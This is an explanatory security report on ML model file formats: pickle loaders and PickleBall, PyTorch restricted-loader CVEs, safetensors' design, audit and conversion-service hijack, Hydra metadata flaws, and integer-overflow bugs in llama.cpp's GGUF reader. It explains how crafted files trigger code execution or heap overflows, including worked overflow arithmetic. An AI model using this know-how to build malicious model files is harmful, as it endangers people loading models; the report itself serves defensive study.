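PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, automates much of that reading. Given the type of model a library is supposed to load, it searches the library's source code for every kind of object such a model can contain and every function needed to rebuild those objects. It then produces a list of what a file may import and a shorter list of functions the file may call. For sentence-transformers, the lists have 1,087 and 61 entries.

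A replacement for Python's pickle module then enforces the lists. If a file imports something that isn't on them, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Many model files contain training records that aren't needed to run the model, so this lets more harmless models load.

The PickleBall paper compares its tool with the restricted loader and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models. ModelScan checks a file's instructions for forbidden functions, while ModelTracer loads the model and monitors what the computer does.

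| Tool | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Benign models flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its list. ModelTracer flags a model that starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. It does not monitor file reads and writes, so it missed models that did their damage that way.

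The scanners may do worse in practice than these figures suggest. Of the 84 malicious models, 82 came from two earlier studies that had found them with scanners, and the other two were the researchers' own. The set therefore leaves out malware that no scanner has caught. ModelTracer did poorly even though the study that introduced it was one of the two sources.

The restricted loader's 37.7% refusal rate is probably too high an estimate for the hub as a whole. All 95 refusals came from four libraries (flair, PyAnnote and two generations of YOLO), and the loader accepted every model from the other twelve. The 15.4% from the larger sample is a better estimate for popular pickle repositories, and the rate for language models is likely to be lower still.

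PickleBall did better on those four libraries but still loaded only 15 of 51 models from the newer YOLO. It writes a policy in a median of 14 seconds, but the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand because their software couldn't analyze it. An attacker might also do harm by combining functions that the policy allows, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack and left open whether one is possible.

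### CVE-2025-32434: a flaw in the safeguard

PyTorch's documentation described the restricted setting as safe, and for years nobody showed otherwise. In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference, Zhou and Song (2025) explained how they had broken it. They noticed that even with the setting on, `torch.load` accepted files in TorchScript, another PyTorch format, which stores a model's calculations as a program alongside its weights. They found several weaknesses in how PyTorch handled these programs and exploited them to run their own code.

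The flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-32434. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1 as affected. PyTorch released the fix in version 2.6.0 eleven weeks before the flaw became public on 18 April 2025, so anyone who updated promptly was already protected from it.

The flaw did the most harm to users who knew about the danger and had turned the protection on because of it, as Zhou points out in the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025). Anyone who loaded strangers' pickle files with the protection off was already exposed.

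The server program vLLM had a flaw that let a malicious model run code on the server. Its developers followed PyTorch's advice and tried to fix this by turning on the restricted setting wherever vLLM called `torch.load`. Because of a mistake in PyTorch, the fix didn't work with version 2.5.1, which came with a standard installation of vLLM, so users were still vulnerable. OSV's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025), the resulting advisory, lists all vLLM versions before 0.8.0 as affected and gives updating PyTorch as the remedy.

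This fits the monoculture argument on a small scale, since many programs depended on one safeguard and it failed for all of them at once. But an attacker still had to persuade each victim to load a malicious pickle file, and vLLM typically loads safetensors instead. There is no published figure for how many people were loading untrusted pickle files with an old version of PyTorch.

More variety among loaders might not have helped either. If PyTorch had no restricted loader, each project would have to write its own, and Kellas and colleagues cite earlier research that catalogued the mistakes programmers make when they try. A shared loader gets more scrutiny, and one fix can protect every project that uses it. vLLM's weakness was that it had no further protection if the loader failed. Running the loader in an isolated environment without passwords or access to other systems would have limited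 the damage whichever part failed.

### More flaws in the same function

Zhou found a second way through the restricted loader, a memory error that became CVE-2026-24747 in January 2026. A PyTorch file stores its raw weights separately from the pickle instructions that describe them, and the loader didn't properly check that the described size matched the actual data. It also allowed an instruction meant for one type of object to act on others. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), a malicious file could use these gaps to corrupt memory and possibly run code. The vulnerability has a severity score of 8.8, and PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes it.

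Cherny, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, reported a very similar size mismatch to PyTorch's security team in December 2025. The team closed the report as out of scope on 29 January, two days after the CVE appeared. Cherny (2026), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, presents the mismatch as a separate discovery and doesn't mention the CVE, but the descriptions are similar enough that the two may be the same flaw.

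The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2026-24747 when it assessed the vulnerability on 30 January, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). But fixes have been slow to reach some users. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists the PyTorch packages in two of its releases, bookworm and trixie, as still vulnerable.

A change in PyTorch can also create a flaw in a program that depends on it. Version 2.8.0 stopped checking by default that sparse tensors, which store only their non-zero values, were consistent. vLLM lets users send prompts as ready-made tensors, which it loaded with `torch.load`. Without this check, a malformed tensor could cause an out-of-bounds write, which could crash the server and might let the sender run code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025). Because the tensor arrived in an ordinary request rather than a model file, a company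 that had never loaded a pickle model could still have been exposed.

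## Safetensors: a format that holds only data

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains no function calls, so its loader only has to check that the numbers are at the positions listed in the file's header, whereas a loader that restricts pickle has to decide which function calls to allow.

### How the file is laid out

A safetensors file has three parts, according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the official loader. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header. The header comes next, as JSON text, and the raw numbers of the tensors fill the rest of the file.

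The header has one entry per tensor. If the first tensor is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of 16-bit weights, its entry is a name followed by `{"dtype": "F16", "shape": [4096, 4096], "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]}`. The offsets are the positions where the tensor's bytes begin and end, counted from the end of the header, so the next tensor begins at 33,554,432. An optional entry called `__metadata__` can hold notes about the model, but only as text strings.

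A safetensors loader can calculate a tensor's size and compare it with the offsets, and it rejects the file if they disagree. A GGUF loader can only calculate the size.

Because the header gives the position of every tensor, a program can also load only the tensors it needs. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, onto eight graphics cards from 10 minutes to 45 seconds. The speed may have attracted some users who cared little about security. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* quotes a developer who said the point was faster loading more than precaution.

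### The attack behind each rule

**The header can't exceed 100 MB.** Eight bytes can express a length of up to 18 billion gigabytes, and a loader that accepted such a length might use up all of the computer's memory reading the header. The limit also makes it harder to disguise a file. Many formats begin with fixed identifying letters, which a safetensors loader would read as a header length. The opening of a PDF file, for example, would be read as a length of about 4 quintillion bytes, far over the limit.

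**Tensors can't overlap**, so they never take up more memory than the file does on disk. Without this rule, an attacker could make a 1 GB file whose header lists 1,000 tensors, each covering the same gigabyte. A program that copied every tensor into memory would then need 1,000 GB.

**Every byte after the header must belong to a tensor.** The loader checks that each tensor begins exactly where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends where the file does. This stops an attacker from adding a second file at the end, whereas GGUF programs ignore such extra bytes. A file that is valid in two formats, called a polyglot, can get past a scanner that reads it as one format when the user's program reads it as the other. An attacker could still list the added bytes as a tensor, but they would then be visible in the header.

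**The format forbids duplicate names in the header.** If a header gave two positions for the same tensor, different programs might load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face's documentation says some loaders may not enforce this rule.

These rules don't cover the values of the weights. A tensor can contain infinities or the special value "not a number", and a program that can't handle them has to check for them itself.

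### What the format leaves out

A safetensors file doesn't describe the calculations that use its weights. For an established design such as Llama's, the transformers library already contains the necessary code, and the developer supplies only the settings in a small text file. A new design needs new code, which the developer often uploads as Python files next to the weights. To run such a model, the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`, and the Python files run with all of the user's permissions.

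*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 model repositories that include Python code, across five model hubs. That number equals only about 2% of the models on Hugging Face alone, but the repositories include DeepSeek-R1. An attacker could copy a model like this, leave its safetensors files untouched and put malware in the Python code.

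Safetensors also has no natural place for the non-tensor Python objects a program needs to resume an interrupted training run, such as the optimizer's settings and the step count. Pickle saves these together with the tensors. With safetensors, the developer has to write them to a separate file in another format, and pickle is the easiest choice.

Old files also keep pickle in use. The adoption study covered 1,032 repositories that existed before safetensors and were still active in 2024. Of those that adopted the new format, 98.7% also kept their old PyTorch files. Programs that still accept those files remain at risk. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in one of Hugging Face's libraries that could let a malicious checkpoint run code. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.0.26.

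### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face wanted an outside review of safetensors before making it the default in transformers. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face ordered the audit in close collaboration with EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the model developer Stability AI. The auditing company, Trail of Bits, lists EleutherAI as the client in its own entry for the audit, *SafeTensors* (2023).

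Two consultants spent the week of 20 March 2023 reviewing the security of the safetensors library. They read the loader's source code and the Python code that connects to it, ran automated checks, and generated random files to test whether saving and reloading a model returned the same data. Their report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023), lists ten findings, none of high severity: three medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined.

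One medium-severity finding was that the loader did not yet enforce the rule against unused bytes. This let the auditors make safetensors files that were also valid Keras models, PDFs, ZIP archives or TFRecords (a format for training data). Their report is a PDF that can also be unzipped to extract the four example files. Another medium-severity finding was an integer overflow when calculating a tensor's size, which let an invalid file pass the loader's checks.

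In a C or C++ program, an overflow like that might lead to an out-of-bounds access. The safetensors loader is written in Rust, which checks for such accesses and stops the program instead of allowing them, so the harm in the auditors' scenario was a crash. The auditors rated the library strong on memory safety but weak on arithmetic, input checking and documentation.

The weak documentation mattered because other programmers had already written their own loaders from it. When a name appeared twice in the header, the official loader rejected the header, Python's standard JSON reader kept the last entry, and a popular Go reader kept the first, so one file could load as two different models. The auditors recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary header and adding an identifying signature and a version number at the start of the file, but the format still has none of these.

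Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings by the end of April. The loader now rejects extra bytes and checks for overflow, and the documentation forbids repeated names. The remaining finding concerned tensors with no elements. Hugging Face banned them, then found that PyTorch and other libraries produce them, and allowed them again.

One finding marked "resolved" was still dangerous. The safetensors project included a script for converting PyTorch files that opened them with `torch.load` without the restricted setting, so a malicious pickle file could run code on the computer converting it. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, as the auditors had suggested for the short term, but the script still loaded files the same way.

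EleutherAI announced that the audit had found "no critical security flaw leading to arbitrary code execution". That was fair for the loader but not for the conversion script, whose severity the auditors had left undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran it on its own servers.

### The conversion service

Hugging Face offered a web page where anyone could enter the name of a public repository and have its PyTorch file converted to safetensors. An official account, SFconvertbot, then sent the owner a pull request (a proposed change that the owner can accept) containing the new file. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that the service ran the same script, and that the warning appeared only to people who used it from a command line.

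HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how an attacker could have run code inside the conversion service's container by submitting a malicious model. The container also held the bot's access token, which the attacker could have used to send pull requests to any repository on the site under the name of a trusted official account. The attacker could also have altered the service to tamper with every model that other people converted afterwards.

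HiddenLayer confirmed on the live service that its code ran and could connect to the internet. It used its own copy to test whether changes would persist. It did not take the token, and it told Hugging Face before publishing. It found no sign that anyone had used the attack but couldn't rule that out.

By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions. The adoption study collected about 43,600 of the bot's pull requests up to August 2024 and found that owners had merged only 13.9%, or roughly 6,000. Some of those were in very popular repositories, such as a Google image model with 3.8 million downloads a month.

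A model altered in this way would still be a valid safetensors file. It couldn't run code on a user's computer, but its weights could contain a backdoor, such as one that makes a face-recognition model always accept one particular face. The format's rules protect the computer that loads the file, but they don't show who made the weights or whether someone has changed them. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension that adds a digital signature to the header and can encrypt the tensors, mainly to protect companies' private models.

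### Python libraries that ran code named in metadata

In January 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported flaws in three Python libraries that could let an attacker's code run while a library loads a model. Two of the libraries load only safetensors files.

All three used Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. One of Hydra's functions takes the name of a Python class and some arguments, and creates an object of that class. The libraries used this function to create parts of the model, taking the names from the model's metadata. But it accepts the name of any Python class or function, so an attacker could name one that runs text as a program. Reading plain-text metadata could therefore run an attacker's code, which is also the central weakness of pickle.

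| Library | Purpose | Where the malicious text could be | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | Speech, language and other models | A settings file packed with the weights in a .nemo or .qnemo archive | Version 2.3.2 (CVE-2025-23304) |
| Uni2TS (Salesforce) | Forecasting from time series | `config.json`, a separate file in the repository | 31 July 2025 (CVE-2026-22584) |
| FlexTok (Apple and EPFL, a Swiss university) | Image processing | `config.json`, or the `__metadata__` entry of the safetensors file | June 2025 |

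A safetensors file could carry the attack only in FlexTok. The file would have been valid, since the format allows any text in `__metadata__`. The official loader would have returned the text unchanged, and FlexTok would then have passed it to Hydra.

As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format, including some of the most popular on the site, but people don't usually run open-weight chat models with any of the three libraries. Transformers passes only simple values from its settings files to a fixed set of classes, which prevents this attack. Other libraries may have made the same mistake. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, nearly 50 of which used Hydra in some way. In April 2026, Cherny reported another NeMo flaw, CVE-2025-33236, that also ran code when a user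 imported a malicious model.

Formats meant to store a complete model as data have had similar security flaws. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined tools that advertise safe loading of whole models, including the "safe mode" of Keras, which describes a model's structure in JSON. It reported six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model run code. A description of a whole model has to name the components to build, and the loader has to turn those names into working code. Safetensors avoids this step by leaving out the model's structure, but another program then has to do it.

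Attackers may not need a flaw. In May 2026, a repository that imitated an OpenAI release reached Hugging Face's trending list and was downloaded over 200,000 times. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it included a Python script, `loader.py`, that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The format of the weights did not protect anyone who ran the script.

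### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

On 8 April 2026 safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts PyTorch and vLLM. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, while two Hugging Face employees still lead the project day to day, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The file format did not change. Hugging Face is working with the PyTorch team on using safetensors inside PyTorch, which could eventually remove the main reason researchers still produce pickle files.

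The Linux Foundation's press release *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) credits Safetensors' move to the foundation with reducing risks from "model architectures and execution". This claim is too broad, because a safetensors file contains no architecture and its loader doesn't execute the model.

The security work since then has mostly concerned how the project publishes its software. According to the notes for version 0.8.0, released in June and reproduced in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026), the project now specifies the exact version of each outside tool in its automated build, so an attacker who takes over one of those tools can't add a new version to the build. The project also now uses trusted publishing, in which the package registry accepts uploads from the build system with a short-lived credential, so there is no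 permanent upload password to steal.

In the same version, the loader began to accept blank space before the header's opening brace, although the documentation requires the brace to come first. A stricter loader would reject such a file, which is a small, harmless case of the disagreement between loaders that the auditors warned about.

The PyTorch Foundation's summer update, *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, lists faster loading and wider hardware support for safetensors but no new audit. Version 0.8.0 can load tensors directly into the graphics memory of Apple computers and has a second way of reading files from disk. The 2023 audit covered neither feature. Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in software packages, lists no known vulnerability in the safetensors package itself.

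### Whether one simple format lowers the risk

Standardising on safetensors makes more people depend on one loader, but that loader may be much less likely to have a serious flaw than a more complicated one. Hugging Face says the library has about 400 lines of code, which two people can read closely in a week, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format that Keras used. PyTorch's restricted pickle loader handles a more complicated task, and researchers found two serious flaws in it within a year.

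Programs that support many formats need many loaders, and the rarely used ones tend to get less attention. The image generator stable-diffusion.cpp had its own pickle reader, written in C++. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47750* describes how a malformed file could make the reader write outside its memory, and advises people who can't update to prefer safer formats such as safetensors.

Writing more loaders for safetensors would not necessarily help either. The bug report *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes a flaw in an independent C loader. One of the loader's functions didn't compare a tensor's shape with its offsets, so a malicious file could cause an out-of-bounds read. The official loader makes that comparison for every tensor. But the bug's reporter found no programs that used the C loader, so the mistake endangered hardly anyone, while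 the same mistake in the official loader would have affected users of both transformers and vLLM.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that everyone uses one well-audited loader with a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If users were instead split equally among five less thoroughly audited loaders, each with a 5% chance, flaws would affect 5% of users a year on average rather than 1%. Having everyone use the single loader therefore reduces the expected harm by four fifths. But the chance of flaws affecting everyone in the same year is 1 in 100 with the single loader, and about 1 in 3 million with the five if their flaws are independent. Someone who mainly fears a single enormous incident could reasonably prefer the five.

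Flaws in different loaders are unlikely to be fully independent, because programmers copy code from one another and misread the same documentation. The worst flaw in the single safetensors loader would also probably do less damage than the same mistake in C++, since Rust turns most memory errors into crashes. These points favour concentrating on safetensors over keeping a mixture of formats that includes pickle.

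A stronger objection is that a format with a reputation for safety makes people less careful about everything around it. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that words like "safe" in a tool's settings and documentation led them to trust it, even where the researchers had broken its security. Nobody has measured whether this applies to safetensors. Still, the conversion service, the Hydra libraries and the fake OpenAI repository all show that attackers can bypass the format without exploiting a flaw in its loader.

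Users of the same format can also use different loaders. The auditors recommended publishing a set of valid and invalid test files so that developers could check that their loaders accept and reject the same files as the official one. The format's rules are short enough to make several carefully tested loaders a realistic goal, and a memory error in one would then not affect users of the others.

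## Memory errors in llama.cpp's GGUF reader, 2024 to 2026

Many programs share llama.cpp's GGUF reader, which is written in C and C++. These languages let a program read and write outside the memory it has reserved, so a missing check can become a security flaw. Researchers reported such flaws in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and most came from the same arithmetic mistake in different parts of the code.

### How a huge count produces a small block of memory

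A GGUF file can hold a list of strings, such as a tokenizer's vocabulary, as an array that begins with the number of strings. In early 2024, llama.cpp's reader multiplied this number by 16, the size in bytes of its record for each string, and requested that many bytes of memory. It then read the strings one at a time and filled in a record for each.

The reader stored the product in 64 bits, which can't hold a number as large as 2⁶⁴. Suppose a hostile file declares 2⁶⁰ + 1 strings, or about 1.15 quintillion:

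(2⁶⁰ + 1) × 16 = 2⁶⁴ + 16

The required size, 2⁶⁴ + 16 bytes, doesn't fit in a 64-bit integer, so the computer keeps only the 16. The reader reserves 16 bytes, enough for one record, then starts filling in more than a quintillion records. From the second record on, it writes past the end of the block. The file doesn't have to contain that many strings, because the reader stops when the file runs out. The file's author can therefore choose how much memory the reader overwrites. A report from Talos, Cisco's security research group, describes this flaw, which is tracked as CVE-2024-21825.

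A reader can prevent the mistake by dividing before it multiplies. The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and dividing it by 16 and rounding down gives 2⁶⁰ − 1. If the file declares more strings than that, the reader rejects it:

`if count > SIZE_MAX / item_size: reject the file`

Here `SIZE_MAX` is the largest size the computer can express. The reader can also compare the count with the number of bytes left in the file. Each string needs at least 8 bytes to store its length, so a 4.9 GB file can hold at most about 612 million strings. By May 2026, llama.cpp's reader had both kinds of check and a limit of about a billion elements per array.

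### The first reports, January 2024

Databricks, a data and AI company, reported six flaws to the project on 23 January 2024. *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, by Archibald, describes five heap overflows and one unchecked table lookup. Four of the overflows came from the reader multiplying a count in the file by an item size. The counts were the numbers of metadata entries, tensors, array elements, and strings in an array. The fifth came from the reader adding one byte to each string's length for an end marker, because adding 1 to the largest 64-bit number gives 0.

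In the sixth flaw, the reader used a type code from the file to look up a size in a table. It didn't check that the code was in the table, so an invalid code could make it use a number from elsewhere in memory as the size.

The project merged fixes on 29 January. The same day, Talos contacted the project about flaws that Talos researcher Francesco Benvenuto had found independently. Talos published its reports on 26 February, and they overlapped heavily with the Databricks findings. For example, the string-array flaw is CVE-2024-21825 in Talos's report and CVE-2024-25668 in Archibald's, so counting CVE numbers would overstate the number of mistakes in the code.

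Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library info->ne heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) describes a different kind of error, which Archibald's post doesn't cover, although Talos says Databricks had reported it too. The reader had room for four dimension lengths per tensor, the most the format currently allows. The file declared how many dimensions each tensor had, and the reader copied that many lengths without checking whether the number exceeded four. The division check wouldn't help here, because no calculation wraps round. The reader now rejects any number above four, which is enough to prevent the overflow.

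### Sums and sizes, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the project disclosed an overflow in the code that loads a GGUF model's vocabulary. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) gives b5662 as the first safe version. (llama.cpp identifies versions by build number and has averaged more than ten builds a day in 2026.)

CVE-2025-53630 followed on 10 July. The reader adds up the tensor sizes to work out how much memory to reserve, but it didn't check that the sum fitted in 64 bits. The demonstration file in the project's advisory, *GHSA-vgg9-87g3-85w8*, lists one tensor of about 15 quintillion bytes and another of about 3.5 quintillion. Each size fits in 64 bits, but together they come to 2⁶⁴ + 1,024, so the sum wraps around to 1,024 and the reader reserves only 1,024 bytes. It then records the second tensor's position as about 15 quintillion bytes after the start of that block.

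The reader reserves this memory only when a program uses it to load the weights as well as the metadata, as the small example program in the demonstration did. A program that uses the reader only for metadata and loads the weights another way would skip the faulty step. The CVE record lists only llama.cpp as affected, so it is unclear how many programs that share the code were vulnerable in practice.

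The fix was incomplete because the same function also calculated the total memory needed for all the tensors, and that calculation could still wrap round. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious file could as a result write at least 528 bytes of its own data past the end of a memory block. The entry, published on 12 March 2026, lists b8146 as the fixed version.

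Six days later Gerganov published llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), an advisory about the size of a single tensor. Its example tensor has dimensions of 1,024, 1,024 and 2⁴² + 1, with 4 bytes per number. One step along the third dimension covers 4 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, which is 2²². To find the tensor's size, the program multiplied this by the number of steps after the first:

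2⁴² × 2²² = 2⁶⁴

That wraps around to 0, so the third dimension added nothing to the total. The program calculated a size of about 4 MB for a tensor that would need more than 18 billion gigabytes.

The reader already had a check for oversized tensors, but it counted numbers rather than bytes. The example tensor has slightly more than 2⁶² numbers, which is below the check's limit of 2⁶³ − 1, but the total passes 2⁶⁴ when the program multiplies by 4 to get bytes. The advisory proposes the division check from the string example, which would reject this tensor. It also proposes checked arithmetic, meaning multiplication functions that report an overflow instead of returning a wrong answer. If the developers used these functions throughout the reader, they wouldn't have to remember to add a separate check for each new calculation.

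The advisory lists versions before b7437 as affected but b7824 as the patched version, so it is unclear whether b7437 through b7823 are safe. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) lists all versions before b7824 as vulnerable, which is the safer reading.

Judging by build numbers, the project released fixes in b7824 in January and b8146 in February, weeks before it disclosed the flaws. This gave other developers time to adopt the fixes, but only those who updated routinely or recognised the changes as security fixes would have done so.

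### An AI agent's audit, May 2026

On 15 May 2026, someone posted six more findings to oss-security, a public mailing list. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), the archived post with its attachment, credits the findings to Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, and gives the same date for discovery and publication. llama.cpp's maintainers don't seem to have responded publicly, so it is unknown whether they accepted any of the findings.

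The finding with the highest score, 9.1, concerns alignment, the rule that every tensor must start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes. The reader accepts any power of two, so a file can set an alignment of 2 GiB and send the reader to a position far beyond the end of the file. On a 32-bit system, the calculation might also wrap around. A 64-bit system would calculate the position correctly and find no data there. The advisory says that 64-bit systems get a wrong answer too, but its calculation uses a 32-bit number. The demonstration file also misstates the length of a setting's name, so the reader would probably reject the file before reaching the alignment.

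A more plausible finding concerns llama.cpp's second GGUF reader, which is written in Python and used to convert and inspect models. According to the advisory, it lacks the limit on dimensions per tensor that Talos found missing from the C code in 2024. If so, the project fixed only one of its readers. The advisory predicts that the program would run out of memory, which is less serious than an overflow.

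The other four findings include limits on strings and arrays that are too high in the reader, and a possible division by zero that the code already partly guards against, according to the advisory.

The maintainers could have dismissed the report without judging its merits. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* asks people to report flaws privately and allow at least 90 days for a fix, and rejects reports written entirely by AI.

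### From a crash to running code

| Flaw | Made public | What the code failed to check | Severity score | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-21825 | 26 February 2024 | Number of strings in an array | 8.8 | 29 January 2024 |
| CVE-2024-21802 | 26 February 2024 | Number of dimensions | 8.8 | 29 January 2024 |
| CVE-2025-49847 | 17 June 2025 | Vocabulary data | 8.8 | b5662 |
| CVE-2025-53630 | 10 July 2025 | Sum of all tensor sizes | 8.9 | July 2025 |
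| CVE-2026-27940 | 12 March 2026 | Total memory for the tensors | 7.8 | b8146 |
| CVE-2026-33298 | 18 March 2026 | Size of one tensor in bytes | 7.8 | b7824 |

The scores reflect what an attacker might achieve, which is more than researchers demonstrated. Archibald's test file made the reader reserve 224 bytes, enough for four metadata entries, and then write 1,280 entries. The program stopped with an error when it next used the damaged heap. Talos ran llama.cpp under AddressSanitizer, which stops a program at its first out-of-bounds access. In the string-array test, it detected an 8-byte write immediately after a 192-byte block. The July 2025 demonstration crashed when the example program tried to print the second tensor's values. *Root Cause Analysis of CVE-2025-53630* confirmed the cause of that flaw and reported that an exploit was still in progress.

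To run code rather than just crash the program, an attacker has to overwrite something useful, such as the address of a function that the program will call later. Operating systems make this harder by loading programs at random memory addresses. Archibald still considered the 2024 overflows fairly easy to exploit, because whoever creates the file can influence how the reader arranges its memory and what it writes there.

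Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, ran code by exploiting a memory error in llama.cpp's sample Android app, not in its GGUF reader. One part of the app could release a block of memory while another was still using it. They also tried to exploit a similar flaw in llama.cpp's web server, where they gained control of the released memory about once in 100 attempts and stopped before running code. An attacker can keep trying against a server but usually gets only one attempt each time a victim loads a malicious model file.

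No one is known to have used these GGUF reader flaws in an attack. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) records CISA's assessment that a demonstration of that flaw existed, with no sign of real attacks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) shows that the later flaw is not on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities and gives it a predicted chance of exploitation below 1%. The malicious GGUF files that Düzgün found in November 2026 instead used chat templates and bytes added after the weights. Still, an attack on a few laptops with a crafted file could easily go unreported.

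Severity scores are also a poor way to rank these flaws. The 2024 and March 2026 assessments in the table both describe a victim opening a malicious file, with the same potential damage. Their scores differ by a full point only because Talos treated the attack as coming over a network, while the 2026 assessments treated it as local. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), a September entry about builds up to b5693, describes an input that triggers an assertion, a built-in check that stops the program. The obvious result is a crash, but the entry's score of 7.5 is based on the flaw exposing data and causing no interruption.

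### Why GGUF's safety from code injection didn't help

One 2024 study rated GGUF secure against code injection. This is a reasonable judgement about the format's metadata and weights, which have no equivalent of pickle's function calls. (Chat templates are a separate risk.)

A file can cause a memory error without containing any instructions. A string count is ordinary data, but a reader that fails to reject an impossible count corrupts its own memory, possibly including an address that determines what the program does next. Unlike a rating for code injection, which depends on what the format allows, the risk of memory errors depends on how carefully developers wrote each reader.

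### How long fixes take to reach the copies

Besides Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, the programs built on llama.cpp include GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects, according to Tokarev and Itach. Archibald adds two Python packages, llm and ctransformers. Ollama also has a separately written GGUF loader with its own flaw. The llama-cpp-python binding makes llama.cpp's functions available in Python. When Archibald's post appeared, Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* advised anyone whose copy of llama.cpp or llama-cpp-python was more than a month old to upgrade as soon as possible.

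A fix can be slow to spread even within the project's own code. llama.cpp contains a copy of the ggml library, which its developers also publish separately. In July 2025 the maintainer of Debian's packages found that the fix for CVE-2025-53630 was in llama.cpp's copy but not yet in the separate library. Debian builds llama.cpp against the separate library, and the newest llama.cpp no longer worked with the library's old version. The maintainer wrote that he planned to ask the developers to update the library automatically whenever someone reported a CVE (Debian list archive, 2025).

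Linux distributions have also been slow to assess the 2026 flaws. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) marks the llama.cpp packages in versions 26.04 and 26.10 as needing evaluation. It also lists version 25.10 as past the end of its support, which came in July, so at least four months after disclosure, Ubuntu still hadn't determined whether its current packages were vulnerable. Users of 25.10 never got a fix from Ubuntu. For the other March flaw, Red Hat (2026) opened a ticket for the community distribution Fedora on 24 March, with the status "new". The ticket doesn't prove that Fedora's package is vulnerable, because a routine update may already have included the fix. Red Hat says in *CVE-2026-33298* that none of its currently supported products are affected.

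Users of desktop programs may find it harder to tell whether they are safe, because the advisories list llama.cpp build numbers. Someone who runs LM Studio or Jan would first have to find out which build the program contains. Copied source code is even harder to track. Dozens of projects started from llama.cpp's Android sample, and their copies did not change when the developers replaced the sample in December 2025.

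Slow updates sometimes protect users, because an old copy of llama.cpp doesn't contain the newest flaws. They do the most harm when someone finds a flaw years after it was introduced, because nearly every copy then contains it.

### A flaw that needs no model file

On 26 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, a flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server. This optional component lets several computers share the work of running one model, and it accepts requests without a password. Before copying data into a tensor, the server checks that the destination is inside the right block of memory, but it skipped this check for tensors with no elements. Anyone who could reach the server over a network could therefore write elsewhere in its memory and crash it or possibly run code, according to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026).

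An attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a model, so an attack could spread to every reachable server as fast as the network allows. But few people run the RPC server. Faisal notes in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026) that someone who uses llama.cpp on a single machine and has never started the RPC server is unaffected. The flaw first appeared in build b11450, probably from September, and the project fixed it in b12658 on 24 November. Nobody had reported an attack or a public exploit when Faisal wrote on 29 November.

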